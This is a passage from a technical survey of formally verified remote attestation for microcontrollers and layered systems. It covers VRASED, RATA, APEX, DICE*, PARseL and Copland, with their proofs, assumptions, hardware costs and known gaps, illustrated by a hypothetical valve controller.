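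The proof must first show that the attacker never learns *K*. A check with the tool Spot confirmed that rules 2 and 6 to 10 together keep other software from reading the key or any memory the routine has written, apart from *Output*. *Output* is safe because rule 4 prevents anyone from running only part of the routine, so *Output* holds a finished HMAC when the routine ends. The routine could also leak information about the key through traces in the processor's registers or through its running time, but assumptions about the compiler and the processor exclude both.

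The last step is a reduction, which the researchers did by hand. It shows that anyone who wins the game could also forge an HMAC. The theorem assumes only that nobody can forge HMACs, but the proof also treats the derived key *k* as indistinguishable from a random number because HMAC produced it. Unforgeability doesn't guarantee this, since an unforgeable function can still produce output with a visible pattern. Cryptographers generally believe that HMAC's output does look random, so the gap probably doesn't weaken VRASED, but the theorem should list this as a second assumption.

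The theorem shows that the attacker's chance of winning becomes negligible as keys get longer, but it does not give that chance for the key length VRASED uses.

In total, the proof has eight parts:

| Part | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|
| The monitor obeys its ten rules | NuSMV checked it |
| The model of the monitor matches its Verilog | Verilog2SMV produced the model automatically |
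| The HMAC function is correct | HACL\*'s developers proved it in F\* |
| The whole attestation routine is correct | By hand, from the F\* result |
| The processor, memory and compiler behave as described | Assumed |
| The measured memory can't change, and other software can't read the key | Spot checked it |
| The attacker learns nothing about the key in any other way | By hand |
| Forging evidence is as hard as forging an HMAC | By hand |

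### What the proof assumes

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues list seven axioms:

| Axiom | About | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Processor | *PC* always holds the address of whichever instruction is running in that cycle |
| A2 | Processor | Whenever the processor accesses memory, *D* holds the address, with *R* = 1 for a read and *W* = 1 for a write |
| A3 | DMA | Whenever DMA accesses memory, *DMAaddr* holds the address and *DMA* = 1; with *DMA* = 0, no such access is possible |
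| A4 | Processor | A completed reset sets every register to zero, including *PC*, before software resumes, and nobody can modify the reset procedure |
| A5 | Processor | Every interrupt sets *irq* to 1 |
| A6 | Compiler | When a function returns, the registers it used are clean |
| A7 | Compiler | The HMAC code is still correct after translation from C to assembly |

Neither the processor core nor the compiler is verified in VRASED. The paper puts verification of the whole microcontroller out of scope and assumes that the chip follows its specification. It remarks that OpenMSP430 satisfies A1 to A5 but does not prove it. No verified compiler existed for chips as small as the MSP430, so the researchers used the standard msp430-gcc and relied on its specification for A6 and A7.

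A6 deserves particular suspicion because compiler conventions usually require a function to restore only some registers before it returns. The next program to run could read any piece of the key left in the others. Anyone who builds on VRASED should inspect the compiled routine or have it clear every register explicitly.

The proof depends on several further assumptions that aren't among the seven:

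- The ROM contains the right routine and the right key, and the five memory regions don't overlap.
- Nobody attacks the chip physically, for example by inducing faults or measuring its power use.
- The compiler and the processor don't introduce timing differences that reveal the key. The 2018 version ruled out timing leaks without this condition, and the published paper added it.
- The synthesis tool that turns Verilog into a circuit does so correctly. The researchers used a commercial one, Xilinx's Vivado.

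These assumptions matter in practice. Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked the built system successfully despite its proofs.

### What VRASED costs

The extra hardware is small, because the monitor only compares addresses and keeps track of a few states:

| | OpenMSP430 alone | With VRASED | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables (which compute logic functions) | 1,842 | 1,964 | 6.6% |
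| Registers | 684 | 721 | 5.4% |
| Logic cells in total | 3,044 | 3,237 | 6.3% |
| Lines of Verilog | 4,034 | 4,621 | 15% |

The memory overhead is larger. The routine takes up about 4.5 kilobytes of ROM, nearly all of it for the HMAC function, and reserves 2,332 bytes of RAM. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report the RAM figure as 3.5 per cent of the address space, but it is more than half of the RAM on an MSP430 with 4 kilobytes and about 14 per cent on one with 16 kilobytes.

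The researchers also describe three ways to erase the working memory instead of reserving RAM for it. The first is to have HACL\* erase it, which would require new proofs. The second is to have the compiler add the erasing instructions, which would mean trusting the compiler with more. In the third, the routine calls the HMAC function again with a key of all zeros. HACL\* always lays out its working memory in the same way for inputs of the same length, so the second call overwrites everything the first left behind. This needs no new proof about HACL\*, but it doubles the running time. All three also need hardware support for erasing RAM at every start, in case the device restarts halfway through the routine.

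Measuring 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million clock cycles, or 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz. Two other designs for small devices give an idea of the range:

| | VRASED | SMART | Sancus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hardware and software | Hardware and software | Hardware only |
| Cycles to measure 4 kilobytes | 3.6 million | 9.2 million | 1.3 million |
| Secure if the device has DMA | Yes | No | No |
| Formally verified | Yes | No | No |

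Sancus is the fastest but adds 12 times as many look-up tables and 22 times as many registers as VRASED. SMART needs slightly less hardware than VRASED because it has no protection against DMA.

The time is proportional to the memory measured. If the valve controller had 48 kilobytes of program memory, measuring all of it at 8 MHz would take about 5.4 seconds. The controller can't respond to interrupts during that time, so it might miss a warning from a pressure sensor. If the wrapper left interrupts on, the warning would restart the controller instead. An operator would have to attest the controller when the valve is in a safe position, or give the sensor its own way to close the valve.

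An attacker can exploit this delay by sending one request after another so that the controller does nothing but measure itself. VRASED has an optional defence that requires each request to carry an HMAC made with *K* and a nonce larger than the last one the device accepted. The device stores the last accepted nonce in flash memory, and two more rules keep other software and DMA from changing it. The 2018 version described this authentication as formally verified, while the published paper says only that VRASED supports it. *Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) later showed that the code for this option leaks information through its running time.

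### Reusing the design

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues expect the method to work for similar microcontrollers, such as Atmel's AVR ATmega. Porting it would start with checking the new chip's specification against the axioms. If an instruction on that chip could reach memory without the address appearing on *D*, A2 would be false and the monitor would have to check another signal. The next step would be adapting the rules and the monitor, then running NuSMV and Spot again. The HMAC proof would still apply, but A6 and A7 would be assumptions about a different compiler.

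Other designs use VRASED as a component. *CASU* (2022) uses it to authenticate software updates before a device installs them. VRASED's routine computes an HMAC of the new software, and the device accepts the update only if the result matches a value in the update request. The update check therefore inherits VRASED's security properties and depends on the same axioms about the processor and the compiler.

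## Proving that code ran, not only that it was present

Correct evidence from VRASED shows what the controller's memory contained when the attestation routine started. It doesn't show what ran before then, what will run afterward, or whether the proof checker has ever run.

### Malware that leaves before the check

Suppose the operator attests all of the controller's program memory at 8:00 and again at noon:

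| Time | Program memory | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Approved software | The controller passes its check |
| 8:05 | Doctored checker | An attacker gets in through a flaw in the network code and replaces the checker |
| 9:30 | Doctored checker | The controller accepts an invalid proof and opens the valve |
| 12:00:00 | Doctored checker | A request for evidence arrives, and the malware restores the approved software and erases itself |
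| 12:00:01 | Approved software | The controller measures its memory and passes |
| 12:05 | Doctored checker | The attacker gets in again |

Both checks pass, although the doctored checker controlled the valve for almost four hours between them. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Checking at unpredictable times doesn't close it, because every request passes through ordinary software on the device, so the malware detects each request before the check starts.

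The controller could instead measure itself very often, but this leaves little time for its normal software. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) consider malware that needs a million clock cycles to get in, act and leave, which is an eighth of a second at 8 MHz. To be sure of catching it, the controller must run its normal software for no more than a million cycles between measurements. VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 kilobytes, so the normal software gets at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22 per cent, of the processor's time. Real malware may be much faster, since changing a single output value can be enough to move a valve.

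### RATA: recording the last change

The same paper proposes RATA, a small circuit added to VRASED that records when program memory last changed. The record is stored in the measured memory, so the HMAC covers it. The attestation verifier picks a time *t₀* and accepts the evidence only if the memory is correct and last changed before *t₀*. An attacker wins the security game if the verifier accepts the evidence even though the memory differed from the approved content at some point between *t₀* and the check.

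To state the rules, let *change*(*X*) mean that the processor or a DMA circuit writes to region *X*:

*change*(*X*) = (*W* ∧ *D* ∈ *X*) ∨ (*DMA* ∧ *DMAaddr* ∈ *X*)

In the version for devices with a trustworthy clock, two rules hold at every step:

*change*(*Record*) → *reset*

*change*(*Measured*) ↔ *update*

When *update* is 1, the hardware copies the current time into *Record*. The double arrow makes the second rule stricter than VRASED's rules, because a circuit that never recorded anything would violate it. Erasing code is also a write, so the malware in the timeline can't erase itself without updating *Record*. At noon, the operator would learn that the memory had changed seconds earlier.

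De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues say that a restart also updates the record, which would reveal that someone had reprogrammed the chip by cable. But the second rule, read literally, forbids updating the record without a write, so a reviewer should check what the circuit does after a restart.

Few cheap chips have a secure clock, so another version uses the attestation verifier's nonces instead. After any change to program memory, the device stores the nonce from the next authenticated request. Suppose it stores *n₁* at 8:00 and the operator's server records the time. If the device still holds *n₁* at noon, program memory has not changed since 8:00. If memory had changed between the two requests, as in the timeline, the device would hold the noon nonce.

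This version depends on authenticating requests. Otherwise malware could change the memory, restore it and then send the device a request containing *n₁*, which would put the old nonce back. RATA relies on VRASED's optional request authentication for this, and Van Dijck and colleagues later found a timing leak in it.

NuSMV checked each version's rules, together with VRASED's, in less than a second. A written reduction shows that anyone who can win RATA's security game can also win VRASED's. The clock version adds 13 look-up tables and 4 registers to VRASED, and the clockless version adds 57 and 27.

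RATA can also shorten the period in which the controller can't respond to its pressure sensor. If the operator has already checked the whole memory, the controller can later attest only the 32-byte record, which takes about a tenth as long as measuring 4 kilobytes.

The records also help against malware that moves between devices to avoid checks. Suppose valve1's memory has been good since 9:00 and valve2's since 10:00, and the server sends both requests at noon. Both controllers were in a good state from 10:00 to noon, so the malware could not have been on either of them then.

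But RATA only looks back. It can't reveal the reinfection at 12:05 until the next check, and it doesn't show that the checker ran.

### APEX: a flag for a completed run

A proof of execution is evidence that a particular program ran to completion after a request and produced a particular output. SMART, the design that preceded VRASED, was meant to provide one by measuring a program and then jumping to its first instruction. This guarantees only that the program starts. An interrupt could stop it permanently, or a DMA circuit could change its output.

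APEX, published in 2020, reverses the order and measures the program after it has run. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, in *APEX*, add a second monitor to VRASED, which controls a one-bit flag called *EXEC*. Three more regions of memory matter here:

| Region | Content | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Program* | The program to run | ER |
| *Result* | Its output | OR |
| *Settings* | The nonce, the boundaries of the other two regions, and *EXEC* | METADATA |

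For the valve controller, one run works like this:

1. The operator's server sends a nonce *n* and the boundaries of *Program* and *Result*.
2. Ordinary software on the controller writes these into *Settings* and starts the proof checker. The hardware sets *EXEC* to 1 at the checker's first instruction.
3. The checker runs and writes its verdict into *Result*.
4. VRASED's routine computes σ = HMAC(*k*; *Program*, *Result*, *Settings*), where *k* comes from *K* and *n* as before.
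5. The server computes the same HMAC for the approved checker, the reported verdict, its own settings and *EXEC* = 1, and compares.

The software in step 2 may be malicious. If it deviates from the protocol, either the HMAC covers the wrong values or the hardware clears the flag. No software can write to the flag, because the designers removed the wires that would allow it.

### When the flag goes back to 0

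When software breaks a rule, VRASED restarts the device, but APEX only clears *EXEC* and the device keeps running. The ten rules below apply at every step. *Start* and *end* are the addresses of the program's first and last instructions, and *Code* is VRASED's attestation routine.

| Rule | Formula | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *change*(*Program*) → ¬*EXEC* | Running a doctored checker and restoring the real one before the measurement |
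| 4 | *PC* ∈ *Program* ∧ ¬(X *PC* ∈ *Program*) → *PC* = *end* ∨ ¬X *EXEC* | Leaving the checker early |
| 5 | ¬(*PC* ∈ *Program*) ∧ X *PC* ∈ *Program* → X *PC* = *start* ∨ ¬X *EXEC* | Jumping into the middle of it |
| 6 | *PC* ∈ *Program* ∧ *irq* → ¬*EXEC* | Using an interrupt to jump between instructions inside it |
| 7 | (¬(*PC* ∈ *Program*) ∧ *W* ∧ *D* ∈ *Result*) ∨ (*DMA* ∧ *DMAaddr* ∈ *Result*) ∨ (*PC* ∈ *Program* ∧ *DMA*) → ¬*EXEC* | Replacing the verdict, or using DMA during the run |
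| 8 | A region's lower boundary is above its upper one → ¬*EXEC* | Invalid boundaries |
| 9 | *Program* overlaps *Code* → ¬*EXEC* | Treating the attestation routine as part of the program |
| 10 | *change*(*Settings*) → ¬*EXEC* | Running the checker first and inserting the nonce later |
| 11 | ¬*EXEC* ∧ X *EXEC* → X *PC* = *start* | Getting the flag back without a new run |
| 12 | *reset* → ¬*EXEC* | Keeping the flag through a restart |

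The table gives rule 9 as the paper's prose explains it. The printed formula instead clears the flag whenever *Program* begins at or before the end of *Code*, or ends after it. Every region with valid boundaries meets at least one of these conditions, so a device that implemented the printed formula could never produce a proof of execution. The formula is presumably a misprint, since the prototype worked, but model checking would not have exposed the mistake because a flag that is always 0 satisfies all ten rules. The formula in the published source files is therefore worth checking before relying on the verification.

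### What the APEX proof establishes

In APEX's security game, the attacker controls all the software on the device. He receives a program and a nonce, and he wins if the attestation verifier accepts his response even though the program didn't run from start to finish between the request and the response. He also wins if the program ran but the verifier accepts a different output. APEX is secure if his chance of winning is negligible.

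The argument has two parts. In the first, Spot confirmed that the ten rules, together with a model of the chip, imply this formula:

{*PC* = *start* ∧ [(*PC* ∈ *Program* ∧ ¬*irq* ∧ ¬*reset* ∧ ¬*DMA*) U *PC* = *end*] ∧ [(¬*change*(*Program*) ∧ ¬*change*(*Settings*) ∧ (*PC* ∈ *Program* ∨ ¬*change*(*Result*))) U *PC* = *first*]} B {*EXEC* ∧ *PC* ∈ *Code*}

Here *first* is the first instruction of the attestation routine, and *a* B *b* means that *b* can happen only after *a*. The routine can therefore find the flag at 1 only if the program ran to completion undisturbed, and the program, settings and result stayed unchanged until the measurement began.

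Taken literally, the formula holds forever after one good run, so it constrains only the first proof after the device starts. The rules cover later proofs because writing a new nonce clears the flag, and only a fresh run can set it again.

The second part is a reduction showing that anyone who forges a proof of execution could also break VRASED. APEX adds nothing to VRASED's assumptions about the processor, but it relies on them in new ways. For example, if some interrupt failed to set *irq*, malware could use it to jump from one instruction inside the checker to another. Execution would never leave the checker, so rules 4 and 5 would not catch the jump and the flag would stay at 1.

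The server also has to choose the program carefully. Rule 7 protects *Result* only once the run starts, so malware can write to it beforehand. Suppose the checker writes "accepted" when a proof is valid and writes nothing when it isn't. Malware could write "accepted" there first, run the genuine checker on an invalid proof, and obtain a valid proof of execution with the wrong verdict. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues advise that such a program clear its output region first. The checker should also copy the command, or its hash, into *Result* so that the server can tell what was accepted.

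### What APEX costs

| | OpenMSP430 alone | With VRASED | With VRASED and APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 1,904 | 1,964 | 2,206 |
| Registers | 691 | 721 | 735 |
| Reserved RAM (bytes) | 0 | 2,332 | 2,341 |

APEX adds 12 per cent more look-up tables and 2 per cent more registers to a chip that already has VRASED. Together, APEX and VRASED add 16 per cent more look-up tables and 6 per cent more registers to the bare chip. The program runs at its normal speed, and producing the proof takes about 0.9 seconds if the program and its output fill 8 kilobytes.

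Checking the rules took NuSMV about three minutes and 280 megabytes of memory, compared with less than a second and 14 megabytes for VRASED. The model now includes the flag and four boundary addresses that can take any value, which greatly increases the number of states.

The program must be self-contained, with one entry and one exit, and it can't modify itself. In a test, adapting an existing fire sensor took about 30 extra lines of C. One of the sensor's functions sounds a buzzer for two seconds, and any interrupt during that time invalidates the proof of execution.

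### Allowing interrupts: PEARTS

Many control systems can't go without interrupts for that long. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) defines a real-time proof of execution, which keeps the integrity guarantees while letting the operating system interrupt the program. The paper's design, PEARTS, works alongside FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system. It needs no custom circuit because it uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some Arm microcontrollers that separates a small "secure world" from ordinary software. PEARTS also logs interference with the program and the program's timing.

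The evidence for PEARTS's security is weaker than for APEX's. The paper states five properties and argues in prose that the design has them, but it gives no machine-checked proof of the design or its code. The measurements show that PEARTS runs on real hardware and how much overhead it adds, but they can't show that the properties hold if an interrupt arrives at a moment nobody considered. For the valve controller, an engineer would have to choose between a verified monitor that forbids interrupts and an unverified design that allows them.

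### Proofs of execution for machine learning

Two designs from 2026 apply the idea to neural networks and other machine-learning models. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on a TrustZone-M microcontroller and ties the result to the request, the code and the model. It keeps the large inference program out of the secure world, so a bug in that program can't compromise the keys there. Protection adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to each inference. Kiri and colleagues assume that the secure-world code has no vulnerabilities, and suggest that it could be tested thoroughly or verified once and reused.

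*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) brings the *EXEC* flag to confidential virtual machines. These machines have no hardware monitor like APEX's, so a modified compiler inserts a call to a software monitor before memory writes and before jumps whose target isn't known in advance. The monitor clears the flag if code outside the requested operation changes the output. A client can then check, for example, that a provider didn't switch to a smaller model. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network.

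The formal verification, done in F\*, covers only the basic functions behind the monitor's policy checks. The guarantee also depends on the compiler catching every relevant write. The compiler skips writes to local variables on the stack, on the grounds that these can't reach the protected regions. A reviewer should check that a skipped write with an out-of-range array index can't reach them either.

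### What a valid proof of execution leaves open

A proof of execution doesn't show that the program is correct. Suppose the valve's checker has a bug that lets an overlong proof overwrite a return address. An attacker could then make execution jump from the code that reads the proof straight to the code that writes "accepted". Every instruction belongs to the approved checker, and execution enters and leaves at the right places, so *EXEC* stays at 1. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope and leave it to the attestation verifier to test or verify the program beforehand. Kiri and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee a correct result if the inference code has a vulnerability.

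Control-flow attestation addresses part of this problem by reporting which path a program took. When APEX appeared, it required too much hardware for chips like the MSP430. LiteHAX, the least demanding design in the comparison, would have roughly doubled the look-up tables and needed 150 kilobytes of RAM on a chip that can address only 64. The attestation verifier must also recognise the valid paths, and their number can grow exponentially with program size. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes newer hardware for microcontrollers that logs an audited program's jumps and sends the log to the remote party in slices. But an attack that changes only data, such as the tank's pressure limit, can follow a normal path. For a small checker, a proof about its machine code is the better defence if the proof covers memory errors and malformed inputs.

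Proof that code ran doesn't show that its inputs were correct. An APEX program can read a sensor's port directly, which prevents malware from inventing the reading, but it can't detect that the sensor itself is faulty or has been tampered with. Cryptographic proofs of a computation have a similar limit. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a zero-knowledge design for autonomous vehicles, assumes that its inputs are genuine. It proposes proofs of execution as future work to connect the inputs to real sensor data, but the sensor would still have to be trusted.

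Finally, a proof that the checker ran doesn't rule out that something else moved the valve. Malware can write to the valve's port before or after a genuine run, and APEX has no rule against this. Preventing such writes requires hardware between the processor and the valve. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one example, a buffer that delays a processor's outputs so that an independent monitor can first inspect how the program ran.

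## Verifying boot code and the order of measurements

VRASED and APEX protect the attestation key with a custom circuit. A manufacturer that can't add one can instead control when software can access the device's secret. The first code to run after a restart uses the secret, then blocks access to it before any other software starts. The Trusted Computing Group's standard for this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), meant for devices in which a TPM would be too expensive, use too much power or take up too much space.

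### Two layers of DICE

The factory gives each valve controller a random secret *u*. Only the DICE engine, which is usually code in read-only memory, can read it. Suppose the engine starts a small boot program *L₀*, which then starts the main firmware *L₁*, including the proof checker:

1. The engine checks the manufacturer's signature on *L₀* and computes *c* = HMAC(*u*; H(*L₀*)).
2. It locks *u* until the next hardware reset, erases its own copies and passes *c* to *L₀*.
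3. *L₀* derives a device key pair (*D*, *d*) = KDF(*c*) and an alias key pair (*A*, *a*) = KDF(*c*, H(*L₁*)). Capital letters are public keys, and KDF is a key derivation function.
4. *L₀* uses *d* to sign a certificate containing *A* and H(*L₁*). It then erases *c* and *d* and starts *L₁*, which signs evidence with *a*.

The manufacturer certifies *D* once, in the factory. If an attacker doctors the firmware, *L₀* puts the doctored firmware's hash in the certificate, and the operator rejects it. If the attacker replaces *L₀* with an old version that has a known flaw, the manufacturer's signature is still valid, but *c* changes, which changes the device key to one the manufacturer has never certified.

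All this depends on *L₀* erasing *c*. If *c* stayed in memory, doctored firmware could compute KDF(*c*, H(*L₁*)) with the approved hash and get the approved firmware's key. It could also compute *d* and sign certificates for any firmware.

Erasure can't protect the key *a*, because the firmware needs it. Malware that breaks into the running firmware can copy *a*, and restarting the controller produces the same key. The stolen key works as long as the operator accepts that version of the firmware.

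### What the DICE\* proof covers

*DICE\** (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) presents the first formally verified implementation of the engine and *L₀*. Mistakes in this code are expensive. Manufacturers cannot patch an engine in read-only memory, and patching *L₀* changes the device key, so they have to issue new certificates and may have to recall devices.

Like VRASED, DICE\* uses HACL\* and C code translated from F\*. The proof establishes three things:

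- The engine and *L₀* compute the right keys and certificates. Because the specification fixes the content of every output, no secret can end up in one by mistake.
- The code has no memory errors such as buffer overflows.
- The code never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address, which prevents leaks through timing and the processor's cache. Secrets have their own data type, and F\* rejects any program that uses this type in either way.

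The third guarantee applies to the C code, and an ordinary compiler can break it. The proof covers an attacker who can control the firmware and tamper with the device's external connections and storage, but it excludes fault injection and leaks of secrets from the factory.

The proof also checks a slightly different formula from the one in step 1. The verified code hashes *u* before using it as the HMAC key. This is probably harmless, but an implementation that followed the formula literally would give the same chip a different identity.

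Most of the F\* code for *L₀* (16,564 of 24,241 lines) is a library that writes certificates in the standard X.509 format. Tao and colleagues proved that the library never writes different contents as the same bytes. Otherwise, an attacker might find modified firmware whose certificate was identical to that of the approved firmware.

X.509 certificates are also awkward to write because each field stores its length before its contents, and the space needed for the length depends on its value. A program that writes from front to back must therefore calculate every length in advance. The DICE\* library writes each certificate from back to front, so it already knows a field's length by the time it has to write that length.

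On an STM32H753ZI microcontroller, the verified code was no larger or slower than a handwritten version:

| | Boot time, unverified | Boot time, DICE\* | Size, unverified | Size, DICE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 786 ms | 689 ms | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| *L₀* | 313 ms | 208 ms | 92 KB | 92 KB |

The verified engine is faster because the two versions use different signature algorithms, and Tao and colleagues attribute the difference in *L₀* to their smaller certificate library. These results therefore don't show that verification makes code faster.

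### Proving that secrets are gone

The weakest part of the DICE\* proof is erasure. F\*'s model of C doesn't describe what remains in stack memory after a function returns. Tao and colleagues therefore declared a function that clears the stack and a property, "stack cleared", that only this function can establish. The proof shows that the engine calls the function after disabling access to *u*, but it assumes that the function clears the stack, because each manufacturer has to write that code for its own chip.

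The function that disables access to *u* has the same problem. On the STM32 it is empty, because the chip has no separate command for this. The hardware hides *u* when the processor leaves a secure mode, and the unverified bootloader is responsible for leaving it. According to the theorem, *u* is inaccessible when the engine finishes, but on this chip that depends on code outside the proof. The bootloader and the chip-specific functions total 815 lines of C and 38 of assembly, while the verified engine has 205 lines of C.

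A later project concentrated on erasure. Gordon and Weinhold (2025), in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, took an existing DICE bootloader in the programming language Rust and added proofs with Verus, a tool that checks conditions written alongside the code. They had no previous experience of verification. Their main property is that each stage clears its memory before the next one starts:

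∀ *i*: *begin* ≤ *i* < *end* ⇒ cleared(*i*)

If one function clears the first part of the range and another clears the rest, Verus automatically deduces that the whole range is clear. But the proof does not define "cleared". A trusted assembly routine does the final erasure by clearing the stack and the registers, then jumps to the next program. If the clearing instructions were deleted but the routine's stated guarantee remained, Verus would still report success.

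| | DICE\* | Verus bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New code in F\* | Existing code in Rust |
| Keys are correct | Proved | Assumed |
| No other copies of the secrets | Proved for outputs and heap memory | Assumed |
| Access to *u* ends | Trusted code | Out of scope |
| Stack is clear | Trusted code | Trusted code |
| Size | 24,774 lines of F\*, including proofs, for 5,256 lines of C | 742 lines of proof for 1,332 lines of code |

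The Verus proof took far less work mainly because it covers much less. Gordon and Weinhold expect to need more proof per line of code as they add properties. For comparison, the proofs of the seL4 kernel are about ten times as long as its code. In a simulator, the last of the bootloader's three stages became 6.6 per cent slower.

For either design, a reviewer should read the compiled clearing routine and check that it clears every place where a secret could remain, including registers. VRASED avoids much of this problem because its monitor keeps other software out of the memory that held the key.

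### Attestation on the seL4 kernel

Somewhat larger devices run several programs at once, so the system has to prevent those programs from accessing the attestation key. The seL4 kernel does this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that determine what memory and other resources each process can use. HYDRA, a 2017 design, was the first to build attestation on seL4.

HYDRA's own code was not verified. *PARseL*, by De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, explains that HYDRA's attestation process starts first and receives access to all available memory. It then starts every other process, handles network requests and computes the evidence. A bug in this process would therefore undermine the isolation that seL4 provides. The process also has to change whenever the device's applications change, which would mean repeating any proof about it.

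PARseL, published in 2023, divides these jobs among several processes:

| Process | Job | Runs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root process | Starts and measures the others | At boot only | No |
| Initial user process | Supplies the list of applications and their permissions | At boot only | No |
| Signing process | Signs measurements on request | Until shutdown | Its main loop |
| Applications | Everything else, including the network | Until shutdown | No, and the design doesn't trust them |

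When an application needs evidence, it sends the attestation verifier's nonce *n* and its own public key *pk* to the signing process, which looks up the application's measurement *m* and returns

σ = Sign(*K*, H(*n*, *pk*, *m*))

where *K* is the device's attestation key. The kernel attaches an identifier to each request, so a doctored application can't obtain evidence with another application's measurement. Including *pk* lets the attestation verifier open a secure channel to the process it has just checked.

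De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used F\* to prove that the signing loop computes σ correctly, has no memory errors and doesn't leak *K* through timing. The proofs of seL4 are in another system, Isabelle/HOL, so the team described the kernel calls by hand and added the descriptions to F\* as axioms. No tool checked that these axioms match what seL4's developers proved.

The project closes only part of HYDRA's gap. Of the 3,900 lines of trusted C code, not counting seL4 and its libraries, 3,200 are verified, but 3,000 of those come from HACL\*. The 600 lines that start and measure the other processes are unverified. If they hashed the wrong part of memory, the signing process would correctly sign a false measurement. Secure boot wouldn't detect this error, because it checks only that nobody has altered the code.

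PARseL measures each application once, when it loads, and the root process does not let applications change their own code, so updates require a restart. On a 1 GHz board, producing evidence for one application took 1.2 milliseconds with an HMAC and 282 milliseconds with a public-key signature.

### When the order is wrong

In PARseL, one process measures all the applications. On a larger computer, measuring tools often measure each other, and an attacker may be able to exploit the order of these measurements. *Orchestrating Layered Attestations* (Ramsdell, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) introduced Copland, a language for specifying which tool measures what, where and in which order. A Copland program is called a phrase.

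Rowe, Ramsdell and Kretz (2021), in *Automated Trust Analysis of Copland Specifications for Layered Attestations*, give the example of a bank that wants to know whether a customer's browser has malicious extensions before it approves a large transfer. A browser monitor can measure the extensions, and an antivirus program in the better-protected kernel can measure the monitor. One phrase for this is

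```
*bank : @ks [av us bmon] +~+ @us [bmon us exts]
```

The bank asks for two measurements. In kernel space (`ks`), the antivirus program (`av`) measures the monitor (`bmon`), which is in user space (`us`). In user space, the monitor measures the extensions (`exts`). The symbol `~` means the measurements can happen in either order. The plus signs control how earlier evidence reaches each side, which doesn't matter here.

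The analysis assumes that an intact tool always reports the truth and a corrupted one always reports that its target is fine. The attacker can corrupt and repair components and can delay measurements, but can't change evidence afterwards. With this phrase, he can hide a malicious extension:

| Step | What happens | State of the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker corrupts the monitor | Corrupted | |
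| 2 | The monitor measures the extensions | Corrupted | Extensions pass |
| 3 | The attacker repairs the monitor | Intact | |
| 4 | The antivirus program measures the monitor | Intact | Monitor passes |

Both results are good, so the bank approves the transfer. The remedy is to replace one symbol:

```
*bank : @ks [av us bmon] +<+ @us [bmon us exts]
```

The `<` requires the left measurement to finish before the right one starts. The attacker must now either corrupt the monitor in the short interval between the measurements or corrupt both the monitor and the antivirus program beforehand. Rowe and colleagues call the first kind of corruption "recent" and the second "deep", and they consider both difficult. Attackers generally face this choice when components are measured from the bottom up, a result that builds on the formal framework in Rowe's *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016).

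The correct order still leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap between the measurements. The phrase sets no time limit, so the length of the gap depends on the device, and an attacker can extend it by delaying the second measurement. An attestation verifier that relies on recent corruption being hard should therefore also limit how long the whole attestation may take.

### From the phrase to running code

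An analysis of the phrase is useful only if the device carries out the measurements in the stated order. Ramsdell and colleagues gave Copland two mathematical definitions. The first, for analysts, turns a phrase into a set of events with rules about which must come first. The second, for programmers, describes execution step by step. The team proved that if the first definition requires event *v* to precede event *v′*, then *v* precedes *v′* in every complete execution under the second. They also proved that every phrase finishes executing, and they checked all of these results in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq.

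In *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols*, Petz and Alexander (2021) extended the result to a compiler and a virtual machine, both written in Coq, that run Copland phrases. Their main theorem is that a compiled phrase always produces its events in the order the phrase requires, and a supporting lemma shows that the evidence has the expected structure.

Coq programs can't call real measuring tools or contact other machines, so the virtual machine records each such call in a log, and the theorem is about the order of the log's entries. Another lemma shows that the log never affects the evidence, so a working implementation can omit the log. Axioms describe how remote machines and parallel tasks behave. The theorem therefore guarantees that the antivirus program runs before the monitor, but not that either detects anything.

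In 2021 the compiler and virtual machine also existed as unverified programs, which the developers had demonstrated in a drone's flight control system. Petz and Alexander planned to replace these programs with verified versions running on seL4. They had not yet finished the component that evaluates the evidence.

### Searching for undetected corruption

The bank's phrase has only two measurements, so attacks on it are easy to find by hand. For larger phrases, Rowe and colleagues automated the search with Chase, a program that looks for situations satisfying a set of logical formulas. The formulas describe the phrase, what each component depends on and what the attacker can do. One more formula states that the target is corrupt but the evidence passes. Chase then lists every essentially different way this can happen.

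An empty list from Chase means that no attack exists under the stated assumptions, which may be strong. In an example from *Semantics, languages and tools for layered attestation*, Chase finds no attack when the analyst assumes that nobody can corrupt the hypervisor (the layer beneath the operating system) and that no corruption happens during the attestation. These assumptions exclude deep and recent corruption, the only kinds that bottom-up measurement does not rule out. Chase's lists under weaker assumptions are more informative because they show what the attacker has to do.

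### The MAESTRO trial

MAESTRO is a set of tools for running Copland phrases on real computers. According to *Trusted Computing Through Layering Attestation* (2025), MAESTRO's developers have either verified its components or generated them from formal specifications, with few exceptions.

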